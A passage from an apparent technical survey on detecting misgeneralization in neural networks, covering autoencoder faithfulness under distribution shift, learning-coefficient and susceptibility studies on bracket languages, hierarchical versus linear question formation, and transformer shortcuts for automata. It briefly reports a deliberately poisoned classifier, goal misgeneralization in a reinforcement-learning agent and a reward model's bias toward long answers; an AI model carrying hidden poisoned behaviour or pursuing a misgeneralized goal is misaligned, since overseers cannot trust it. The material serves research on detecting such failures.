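As a remedy, the researchers added a training objective that rewards features for having predictable effects on the output. In English, this produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did change what the model wrote, though large changes made the text ungrammatical. The method found no such features in Dyck-2 or Expr. Menon and colleagues think this is because the new objective favours features with simple, nearly linear effects, whereas matching brackets and counting expressions depend on attention.

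An autoencoder can also miss a property that the model represents. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each autoencoder design makes assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. Two common designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK uses the same number of features for every input, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. The paper also introduces SpaDE, which groups activations by distance and can use different numbers of features for different inputs.

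Hindupur and colleagues compared four autoencoder designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE) on a transformer trained on the same kind of simple English grammar. The parts of speech formed clusters with different numbers of dimensions, so TopK needed a different setting for each. ReLU and JumpReLU produced less specific features. SpaDE's best features identified parts of speech with no false positives or misses. But Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general, and the experiment did not test whether its features affect the model's output. If an autoencoder has no feature for bracket depth, the model may still compute depth in a form that the autoencoder's design cannot isolate.

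### Checking explanations on shifted data

These results suggest that researchers should test an explanation on shifted data before relying on it. Formal languages make this easy because the rule shows which changes to try, such as deeper nesting or new structures. Researchers can compare a simplified model with the original without knowing the correct answers, by checking whether the two make the same predictions.

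Researchers can also use shifted data to build the explanation. Friedman and colleagues expect clustering to work better at greater depths if the data used to find the clusters includes deeper strings. But they warn that this may not be enough, because a feature can be essential for generalization and still account for little of the variation between activations. A projection that keeps only the directions with the most variation would drop such a feature.

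In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried a repair of this kind on language models. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar but reconstruct a model component's output from its input. Both rely on a dictionary, a list of directions in activation space learned from ordinary text. When the kind of text changes, the model may use other directions, and then the dictionary no longer fits.

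To measure the mismatch, the researchers compare the r main directions of the dictionary with the r main directions of the activations on the new text. Let P and Q be the matrices that project onto these two sets of directions. The "faithfulness gap" Δ is the size of P − Q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d measure how strongly the new activations use each of their d main directions, from strongest to weakest. Lim and colleagues prove that

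½(λ_r − λ_{r+1})Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ ½(λ₁ − λ_d)Δ².

The extra loss is the error added by projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's directions instead of the best r directions. If λ_r is larger than λ_{r+1}, any mismatch makes this loss positive.

Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, without changing which features are active on a given input. It needs about 2,000 unlabeled activations from the new text and takes under three seconds on the two smaller models they tested. They measured faithfulness by removing the 32 most important features and seeing how far the model's score for its prediction dropped. On prompts designed to induce hallucinations, the repair raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96 for a transcoder on GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for an autoencoder on the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

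Closing the gap does not guarantee faithfulness. When Lim and colleagues used only the rotation on GPT-2, the gap fell from 7.63 to zero, but the faithfulness measure dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. Using both steps left a gap of 1.59 but gave the highest faithfulness. A dictionary can therefore have the right directions overall and still assign the wrong direction to each feature.

All these checks and repairs need examples of the new inputs. Anyone who also knows the rule can find the misgeneralization by running the original model on those examples, as with `)(`. A validated explanation may then help locate the cause, such as attention leaking to other brackets at greater depths. Without the rule, a researcher can still check that an explanation matches the model on those inputs, but has less guidance about which other shifts to try.

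## Measuring a rule's complexity in the loss landscape

A transformer that counts brackets and one that checks nesting can have the same loss on familiar strings, but perturbing their weights may raise that loss at different rates. Wang and Murfet used this difference to work out which training strings would push new models towards one rule or the other. The measurements require only familiar strings, so they might also form the basis for a detector.

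### The local learning coefficient

The loss L(w) measures how badly a network with weights w predicts the labels in its training distribution. It defines a landscape with one horizontal dimension for each weight and the loss as the height. Training moves the weights downhill to a point w* near the bottom of a valley.

The local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the valley narrows towards the bottom. Let vol(ε) be the volume of weight settings near w* whose loss is within ε of L(w*). Then

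λ = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε approaches zero.

Halving the permitted extra loss therefore multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ). A high coefficient means that the loss constrains the solution tightly, and a low one means that the weights have a lot of slack. Three toy networks with two weights, a and b, show how this works:

- If the loss is a² + b², the permitted region is a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1.
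- If the loss is a², the second weight has no effect. The region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is a²b², either weight can vary freely when the other is zero. Here too λ = 1/2, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes.

When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have redundant weights and a lower λ. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which deals with such models.

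Nobody can calculate these volumes exactly for a real network, so researchers start at w* and take many training steps with added random noise, while a weak pull keeps the weights near w*. The estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss, where n is the number of training examples and β controls the noise. For each bracket model, Wang and Murfet used four runs of 5,000 steps. They kept the steps very small because larger ones tended to make the process unstable.

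### Why the posterior favours the lower coefficient

Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w) over weight settings. After n examples with average loss Lₙ(w), the posterior probability of each setting is proportional to φ(w)exp(−nLₙ(w)). The share of the posterior near a solution w* depends on Z, the integral of this expression over the region around w*. Z can be approximated in three steps.

1. Take out the factor exp(−nLₙ(w*)). What remains is the integral of exp(−n × extra loss), weighted by the prior.
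2. This exponential is close to 1 where the extra loss is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where it is far above. The integral is therefore roughly vol(1/n).
3. Near the bottom of the valley, vol(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so vol(1/n) is roughly n^(−λ).

The negative logarithm of Z is called the free energy, F. The steps above give

F ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ ln n,

where the omitted terms grow no faster than ln ln n. Lower free energy means higher posterior probability. If solutions A and B have equal loss, the odds in favour of A are about n^(λ_B − λ_A). With a million samples and a coefficient that is higher by 1 for B, the odds are about a million to one in favour of A, leaving the lower-order terms aside.

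This holds only if the losses are very nearly equal. The bracket models trained on 200,000 strings, and ln 200,000 is about 12.2, so an average loss 0.00006 lower per string for B would cancel the effect of a difference of 1 in the coefficient. Two models that both score above 99% on familiar strings could easily differ by more than that.

### Strings that are harder for one rule

The coefficient of a solution depends on the training data as well as the weights. A susceptibility measures how a small change in the data affects a quantity such as the coefficient. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities for neural networks. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly its magnetization responds to a magnetic field.

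Let φ now stand for the extra loss near a solution, and let ℓₓ be the loss on a single string x. The susceptibility of the solution to x is

χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where the covariance is taken over the weight settings that the noisy steps visit. Giving x more weight in the data makes settings that do badly on x less probable. If these settings have low overall loss, removing them raises the average extra loss, and the susceptibility is positive. Wang and Murfet call such a string "hard" for the solution. They can calculate its susceptibility without retraining the network.

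They then looked for the smallest change to the data that would raise Equal-Count's coefficient and lower Nested's by the same amount. If the two rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, the solution is to change each string's weight in proportion to the susceptibility gap, χₓ(Equal-Count) − χₓ(Nested). Strings with a large positive gap should favour nesting, and those with a large negative gap should favour counting.

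To measure the gap, Wang and Murfet took 30 of the original 270 models and calculated their susceptibilities to 1,024 familiar strings. They ranked the models by their scores on the separating strings, then compared the top three, which scored about 91%, with the bottom three, which scored 11%, 0.1% and 0%. The strings with the most extreme gaps included two recognizable types:

| Type | Example | Depth at each position | Harder for |
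|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nested | `(()())))` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | Nested |
| Almost equal | `))(()())` | −1, −2, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | Equal-Count |

Both examples have three opening and five closing brackets, so both rules reject them. An almost-nested string is a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets. In an almost-equal string, the bracket counts differ by two and the depth tends to be negative more often than positive.

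Choosing the second type took some human judgement. The strings with the most negative values of χₓ(Nested) − χₓ(Equal-Count) were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used the unbalanced strings, whose values were nearly as extreme.

### Retraining 100 models on each dataset

Wang and Murfet made two datasets by replacing some of the original negative examples with new strings. One dataset contained two copies each of about 18,300 almost-nested strings, and the other contained four copies each of about 19,000 almost-equal strings. Neither contained any separating strings, so every training string still had the same label under both rules.

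They first measured the coefficients of 15 existing models on each dataset. They then trained 100 new models per dataset, using ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders.

| Training data | Coefficient of Nested models | Coefficient of Equal-Count models | New models' mean accuracy on separating strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| Almost-nested strings added | Rises substantially | Hardly changes | 0.004 |
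| Almost-equal strings added | Falls a lot | Falls less | 0.497 |

Accuracy is measured by the nesting rule, so the almost-nested strings made all 100 new models follow Equal-Count. The almost-equal strings produced more models that follow Nested, but not in the way Wang and Murfet intended. They had expected these strings to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but the coefficient fell for both rules, and fell further for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes.

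The almost-equal strings may have had a weaker effect because they were already more common. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 were almost-equal and about 500 were almost-nested.

The first result may have a simpler explanation. In an almost-nested string, the depth becomes negative only at the last two positions. A model that checks nesting imperfectly could miss this, but counting the brackets reveals the error. Such strings might therefore encourage counting whether or not the coefficient matters. Wang and Murfet compared their datasets with the original one, but not with datasets of difficult strings chosen more simply, such as by their loss. The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can find useful strings, but not that they are needed to find them.

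### From the posterior to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes the Bayesian posterior, but networks are trained by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the correspondence between the two is a hypothesis, and they regard their retraining results as further evidence for it. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

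Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. They find a weaker claim more reasonable, namely that training reaches each low-loss region about as often as its volume would suggest but does not follow the posterior within it.

The original bracket models were trained on 200,000 strings. With that many strings, a difference of 1 between the two rules' coefficients would give odds of about 200,000 to one, so almost every training run should produce the same rule. But the same data produced both rules, depending on the initial weights and the order of the strings. Either the two rules had almost the same free energy, or training did not end where the posterior concentrates.

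Susceptibilities have a related limitation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, a 2026 paper on how networks respond when training continues, points out that susceptibilities come from weights sampled around a trained network. They do not show how much the response would vary if training continued. Retraining many models, as in the bracket experiment, is a more direct check.

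### Can the coefficient reveal a wrong rule?

In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet first sorted the models by their behaviour on the separating strings, so the experiment does not test the coefficient as a blind detector. In a blind test, researchers would start with unsorted models and try to infer each one's rule from measurements on familiar strings alone.

Such a test would need to establish what a high or low coefficient means for its task. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. These networks often memorize their training examples first and learn to generalize much later, which is called grokking. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost zero training loss, but the generalizing one has a lower coefficient. Estimates of the coefficient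 from the training data alone tracked when the networks began to generalize.

In reinforcement learning, a low coefficient can instead accompany the wrong behaviour. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was often but not always in the top-left corner of a grid. The mouse first learned to head for the corner, then to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell sharply and the coefficient rose.

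Elliott and colleagues prove a version of the free-energy formula in which regret takes the place of loss. It implies that the posterior can favour a simple policy with higher regret until the number of episodes n reaches a critical value, given by

n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

If going to the cheese has a coefficient 10 higher and a regret 0.01 lower than going to the corner, the posterior favours going to the corner until about 9,100 episodes. Unlike the two bracket rules, these policies differ in training performance. A simplicity preference could therefore cause goal misgeneralization even when some training episodes separate the goals.

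Another difficulty is that the coefficient depends on how a rule is implemented. In every run, Elliott and colleagues saw the coefficient gradually fall after the mouse had learned to go to the cheese, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) explain theoretically how this can happen. They study Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a written program, and allow random errors when the program is read. Two programs with identical outputs can respond differently to these errors, which gives them different loss geometry. For example, a program that corrects errors as it runs has more slack.

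This sensitivity to implementation helps in studying how a network computes, but a misgeneralization detector has to identify which rule the network has learned. Two counting models could have different coefficients, and a counting model could have the same coefficient as a nesting model.

Of these studies, Scherlis and Belrose's comes closest to a detection test. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to do well on its training images but badly on a separate "poison" set, and compared it with a normally trained network that had a similarly low training loss. For each network, they estimated the volume of nearby weight settings that gave almost the same outputs. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when they estimated it using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

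The measurement therefore did not require the poison set, but it still required a normal network for comparison. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, and its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. The experimenters deliberately trained the poisoned network to generalize badly, so the result does not show whether volume would distinguish two rules that arise naturally from the same data.

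The choice of data can affect these measurements too. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss to separate memorized information from features that generalize. The separation was cleaner when the researchers measured curvature on a denoised dataset instead of the full training data. An evaluator who does not know which examples are misleading may be unable to build one.

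### Cost and larger models

Estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation. For each bracket model, four runs of 5,000 steps with 1,024 strings per step require about 20 million string evaluations, whereas training the model took one million. Wang and Murfet also reweighted the training text of a language model with three million weights to change how readily it formed induction heads. Estimating the susceptibilities for that experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

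In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a much larger model, a reward model with nine billion parameters. Reward models score language models' answers during training, and they often prefer long or elaborately formatted answers. The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the model's loss on a benchmark for this bias, then retrained the model with new weights on the comparisons.

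Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the benchmark's hard cases, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy cases, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers knew from the benchmark which bias to look for, so this tested whether they could correct a known bias rather than find an unknown one.

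The new weights did help the researchers explain an unexpected side effect. On harmless questions that a model should answer, accuracy on the easy cases fell by 44.1 percentage points. The researchers suspected that the correction against length had wrongly suppressed training comparisons in which a full answer beats a short refusal. They found 2,112 such comparisons with unusually low weights. Restoring these weights to their original value and retraining reduced the drop to 13.3 points.

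The susceptibility estimates took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, and each new set of weights required a full retraining. Reusing the same weights on other models raised accuracy on the hard cases by 16.0 points for a smaller model in the same family and 13.6 points for a larger one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which is from another family.

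## Question formation: word order or sentence structure

In the bracket experiments, a string as short as `)(` distinguishes the candidate rules. In the question-formation task, which also has more than one candidate rule, a network turns an English statement into a yes/no question. Its training examples fit both a rule about word order and a rule about sentence structure. Researchers have used this task to study what determines which rule a network learns.

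### The task

The task comes from a debate about how children learn language. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that reveal which rule English questions follow, yet they all learn the one based on sentence structure. He concluded that humans have an innate bias towards structural rules. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, asked which neural networks have such a bias.

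The sentences came from a context-free grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. Such a grammar is a set of rules that build sentences from phrases and can place one phrase inside another. Every statement has an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", and some also have a relative clause with its own auxiliary. To form a question, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary.

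| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The walrus does see the dogs that do bark. | Does the walrus see the dogs that do bark? | Does the walrus see the dogs that do bark? |
| The walrus that doesn't sing does dance. | Doesn't the walrus that sing does dance? | Does the walrus that doesn't sing dance? |

In the first statement, the relative clause comes at the end, so the first auxiliary is also the main one. In the second, the relative clause interrupts the main clause, which linguists call centre embedding, and puts "doesn't" before the main auxiliary. All the training questions are formed from statements like the first or statements with no relative clause. Centre-embedded statements appear in training only as copying exercises, where the network repeats them unchanged. A marker at the end of each statement indicates whether the network should copy it or turn it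 into a question.

To find out which rule a network had learned, McCoy and colleagues gave it 10,000 centre-embedded statements to turn into questions. They checked only the first word of each answer, because most networks made unrelated mistakes in the rest. The hierarchical score is the share of answers that begin with the main auxiliary. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

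### Architecture and random seed

McCoy and colleagues used pairs of recurrent networks, one to read the statement and one to write the output. They combined three types of recurrent network with three attention settings and trained 100 copies of each combination. With location-based attention, the writing network chooses where to look without regard to the words there. With content-based attention, it takes the words into account. The median hierarchical scores were:

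| | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | (failed on familiar sentences) | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

This pattern would have been hard to predict from the designs. Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs seems to come from how they store numbers. A GRU keeps the values in its state within a fixed range, whereas some of an LSTM's values can grow without limit, which helps it count. Counting words is a way to track their positions, so it may make the linear rule easier to learn. Limiting the LSTM's values raised its score with location-based attention from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

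The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, also affected the scores. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90% across seeds. Fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT vary in a similar way.

A second task tested whether the successful networks preferred structure in general. The network puts a sentence such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). On sentences where the two rules give different answers, every network that processed words in sequence scored 5% or less, including those that had preferred the hierarchical rule for questions.

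Only one design did well on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. The researchers gave it the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, and its computations followed that tree. With incorrect trees, it scored 5% and 7%. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same tests to networks with a built-in stack.

### Training time and objective

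*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers seemed to learn only the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed this partly to stopping training too soon. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on familiar examples levels off. At that point, transformers of the best depth had an average hierarchical score below 40% on questions, but the average rose to almost 90% after 300,000 training steps.

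Murty and colleagues call this delayed change structural grokking. Unlike in ordinary grokking, the network starts from another rule rather than from memorization. They trained ten transformers at each of five depths, from two to ten layers. Most of the intermediate-depth models eventually scored above 80%, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) points to the training objective as another difference from the earlier experiments. Murty and colleagues trained their transformers as language models, which learn to predict every word of the statement and the question, while the earlier transformers learned to predict only the output. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks, including German questions. Only language modelling produced high scores on all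 of them. Its average on English questions was about 76% over five seeds, and some runs reached 100%.

The other objectives failed on English questions even after 300,000 steps, so longer training alone does not explain the difference. Changing the depth, width or number of heads did not close the gap. The best alternative averaged 60%, with three perfect runs out of five. It was also the most similar to language modelling, since it used the same kind of transformer but counted only errors in the output.

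### The copied statements

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the choice of rule to the copying exercises. They kept the ambiguous questions fixed, varied the statements to copy, and trained 50 language models on each dataset. All the models were perfect on familiar questions. None of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements to copy, but most did when every copied statement was centre-embedded.

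Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with simpler ones made the models much less likely to follow the hierarchical rule. With 99% simple statements, the models consistently followed the linear rule and scored 0%. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded statements raised the score to about 25%, the same as guessing among the four auxiliaries, because these models had learned neither rule for such sentences.

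Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to the demands of predicting centre-embedded statements. After "the walrus that the dogs do chase", the next auxiliary has to be "does" or "doesn't", because it must agree with "walrus", not the nearer "dogs". So although the data are ambiguous about how questions are formed, they contain evidence that English has a hierarchical structure. This may also be why language modelling helps, since the other objectives do not require a network to predict the statement before copying it.

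The mixtures also affected how steadily a model followed a rule. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and measured its instability by total variation, the average change in the hierarchical score between consecutive tests:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the set of tests. Over 150 tests, a single clean switch from 0% to 100% adds less than 0.01, whereas a score that moves by 20 percentage points every time gives 0.2. In these mixtures, every stable run ended at about 0% or 100%. Unstable runs swung between the rules and often ended in between.

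Instability could be a warning that a model has not settled on a rule, but detecting it requires questions on which the two rules give different answers. Training loss and accuracy on familiar questions were smooth even in the unstable runs.

The variety of the copied statements also affected what the models learned. When all the statements were centre-embedded but had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had copied and guessed on very different ones. Training was unstable with five to 20 structures, and with at least 50 the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. A test that used only the copied structures would therefore have missed that the models with the least varied training had not learned a general rule.

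*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to natural text. It trains language models on two versions of Wikipedia in each of four languages, one with sentences that support the hierarchical rule and one without them.

### Which grammar explains the data best

Ahuja and colleagues propose that language models prefer the hierarchical rule when it gives the simplest good account of the training sentences. To test this, they compared grammars using Bayes' rule:

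p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G).

Here D is the training data and G is a grammar that might have generated it. The likelihood p(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the data. The prior p(G) is higher for smaller grammars. For example, each extra type of phrase halves one of the prior's factors.

Grammars for pairs of statements and questions would be complicated, so the researchers used single present-tense sentences. They wrote a context-free grammar for the hierarchical rule, in which the verb agrees with its subject, and a regular grammar, equivalent to a finite automaton, for the linear rule, in which the verb agrees with the nearest noun. A rule in a context-free grammar can split a phrase into two smaller phrases, while a rule in a regular grammar can only produce one word and then continue with the rest of the sentence.

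Both grammars can generate the same 120 ambiguous sentence types, where a type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The context-free grammar has 25 phrase types and 38 rules, and the regular one has 41 phrase types and 63 rules. For comparison, the researchers added a grammar that lists every sentence type and a one-state grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other. They repeated the comparison with simpler grammars that share only 12 sentence types. The table gives logarithms, so values closer to zero are better.

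| Grammar | Prior (120 types) | Likelihood (120 types) | Posterior (120 types) | Posterior (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

On the 120 types, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but the hierarchical one scores better overall because it is much smaller. Transformers trained on sentences of these types chose the hierarchical verb form almost 100% of the time. On the 12 types, the one-state grammar scores best overall, and transformers trained on these chose the hierarchical form about half the time.

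The agreement is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues describe it as a correlation. Comparing only the hierarchical and linear grammars would have given the wrong prediction for the 12 types. Two-layer transformers trained on those types followed the linear rule, so the outcome does not depend on the data alone. The margin also depends on how well the researchers wrote the grammars. After an automatic search simplified them, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the 120 types shrank from 229 to 67.

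This method can be used as a detector without the network, which is an unusual advantage. But someone has to write down the candidate grammars, and the method makes the same prediction for every random seed, even though networks trained from different seeds can learn different rules.

### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for parts of a network that follow different rules. They took a question-forming language model after 15,000 steps, when it did not yet generalize hierarchically, and attached a gate to each of its 48 attention heads. They then froze the model's weights and trained only the gates, with a penalty for leaving them open. At the end, every gate was fully open or fully closed. The heads that remained depended on the goal of this pruning:

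| Goal of the pruning | Hierarchical score |
|---|---|
| None (full model) | 30% |
| Do well on the training data | 23% |
| Do well on separating questions | 100% |
| Do well on the training data and badly on separating questions | 0% |

The subnetwork that scored 0% was still perfect on familiar questions, so it behaved exactly like the linear rule. Both subnetworks persisted as training continued, even when the full model moved closer to the hierarchical rule.

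Pruning might create these rules instead of finding them, since there are about 280 trillion ways to choose which of the 48 heads to keep. The same procedure produced only guesses on networks with random weights, but it might still combine parts of a trained network in a way that the full network never does.

A second control answers this objection better. After the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, pruning no longer found a linear subnetwork. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, pruning found no subnetwork that was perfect on both familiar and separating questions. The two subnetworks therefore seem to be a product of ambiguous training data. In models with one head per layer, however, pruning on average found neither subnetwork, although the full models scored about 70%.

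If a network contains both rules, "the rule it learned" can mean the rule its output follows or any rule that parts of it can carry out. The model at 15,000 steps contained a working version of each rule but followed neither consistently. Finding a mechanism for either rule therefore does not show which rule the network's output follows.

Pruning is not a blind detector either, because the researchers used 1% of the separating questions, or about 100, to find the subnetworks.

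### Tree-structured computation

Murty and colleagues tried a tree-structuredness score, which needs only sentences like those in the training data. A tree-structured network combines words into phrases and phrases into larger ones, and the score measures how closely such a network can approximate a transformer's internal computation. They calculated the score on 10,000 training examples at regular intervals during training and compared a shallow, an intermediate and a deep transformer on each task.

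The transformer of intermediate depth, which generalized best, had the highest score on both tasks. Two other proposed indicators, the size of the weights and the concentration of attention on a few words, failed because they increased in all the models and were highest in the shallow ones, which never learned the hierarchical rule.

Tree-structuredness is therefore useful for choosing a depth, but not yet for judging a single model. It rose during training at every depth, and there is no known threshold above which a model follows the hierarchical rule. The trees that best matched the models' computations also came to resemble correct grammatical trees whether or not the models generalized.

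The measure did give reason to doubt a model that had passed a behavioural test. The longer 2024 version of *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* examines a transformer trained on the tense task to predict only the output. This transformer scored nearly as well as a language model on the separating sentences, but its tree-structuredness stayed low throughout training. A probe for grammatical categories, such as "singular noun", was 50% accurate on this transformer's final layer and 99% accurate on the language model's.

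Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a third rule, which makes the verb agree with the first noun. In the tense dataset, the first noun is always the main verb's subject, so the test sentences meant to tell rules apart cannot distinguish this rule from the hierarchical one. A sentence with two verbs could, such as "my zebra that the yaks amuse swims", where the first-noun rule would wrongly produce "amuses". The researchers did not report this check for the suspect model, so the third rule remains a plausible guess. Still, an internal measure had pointed to a gap in the test set that was not apparent from the model's high score.

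### Attention to the main auxiliary

Li and colleagues tested whether attention on familiar questions predicts the rule, as they had done with brackets. They used 79 language models trained by the procedure of Qin and colleagues, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. All the models were perfect on familiar questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so differences in architecture cannot explain the result.

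The researchers looked at the marker that tells the model to form a question. They picked out heads in the first three layers that gave more than 0.2 of their attention from this marker to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar examples. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Li and colleagues counted a model as hierarchical if it gave the main auxiliary an average probability above 50% on the separating questions. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply these numbers:

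| | Hierarchical | Not hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Does not have the head | 8 | 12 |

The test classifies 72% of the models correctly, compared with 67% for calling every model hierarchical. Treating a missing head as a warning of misgeneralization would catch only 12 of the 26 models that had not learned the hierarchical rule, and eight of the 20 warnings would be false. The corresponding test on brackets caught almost all such models. The AUROC here is 0.76, compared with 0.72 for general attention statistics that do not refer to auxiliaries.

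The pattern's definition may limit its accuracy. In every familiar question, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that follows the linear rule and finds the first auxiliary would fit the definition as well as one that follows the hierarchical rule. The association still held across a wide range of thresholds for both the amount of attention and the share of examples.

The heads also do not appear to cause the behaviour they predict. When Li and colleagues replaced each such head's attention with its average pattern, the mean hierarchical score rose by 0.2 percentage points, and when they used uniform attention instead, it fell by 0.7 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and all 59 models stayed perfect on familiar questions. As with the bracket models, backup heads or a shared cause could explain this.

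## Shortcut algorithms for memory, state tracking and recursion

The training data for question formation fit two rules, but a network can also go wrong when its training data point to a single rule, because it may compute that rule with a method that works only on familiar inputs. Transformers are prone to this on tasks that seem to require many sequential steps, because they have a fixed number of layers and so cannot take one step per symbol on a long string.

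### Simulating an automaton in a few layers

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers can track an automaton's state without stepping through every state. It defines a shortcut as a network that gives the correct state after each of T symbols but whose depth grows more slowly than T. A shortcut in this sense can be exactly right, unlike the crude heuristics of some bracket models.

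One general method treats each symbol as a function from states to states. In the parity automaton, the symbol 1 swaps the states "even" and "odd", and 0 leaves the state unchanged. On `1011`, a network can first combine the symbols in pairs, so that `10` becomes a swap and `11` becomes no change. Combining the two gives a single swap, which takes the automaton from even to odd. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so 8 symbols take three rounds and 100 take seven. Liu and colleagues prove that this method works for every finite automaton.

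A transformer can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, regardless of the string's length. The proof relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965), which breaks automata down into simpler ones, much as whole numbers factor into primes. If the parts are counters that wrap around and memories that a new symbol can overwrite, a transformer can simulate each part in one layer. An automaton that tracks every possible reordering of five objects contains a more complicated part. For such automata, transformers of moderate width need more layers as strings grow, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

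To see whether training finds shortcuts, the researchers trained transformers with one to 16 layers on random strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings for every automaton. Typical runs could be much worse. For eight-layer transformers on parity, the best run reached 99.7%, but the median was about 85%.

### Parity by counting

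A transformer can compute parity with a single layer. A head that spreads its attention evenly computes the fraction of 1s, which together with the position gives the number of 1s. The feedforward part of the layer then converts that number into "odd" or "even".

This second step is the weak point because the answer flips every time the count rises by one. A standard feedforward component has no periodic function to continue this pattern, so it has to learn the answer for each count from examples.

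Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. Such a string has 20 ones on average, 28 or more about 0.8% of the time, and 36 or more about once in 11 million strings. If each symbol in a test string has a 90% chance of being 1, the average rises to 36, so the network must give answers for counts it almost never saw in training.

The transformers' accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half in either direction, while LSTMs stayed perfect. Their accuracy was also lower for counts that were rarer in training, as the counting explanation predicts. Low counts caused more errors than high ones, even though every string passes through the low counts first. In training, low counts occur almost only near the start of a string. The network may have learned to rely on this, since randomly shifting the position numbers during training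 greatly improved its accuracy on low counts.

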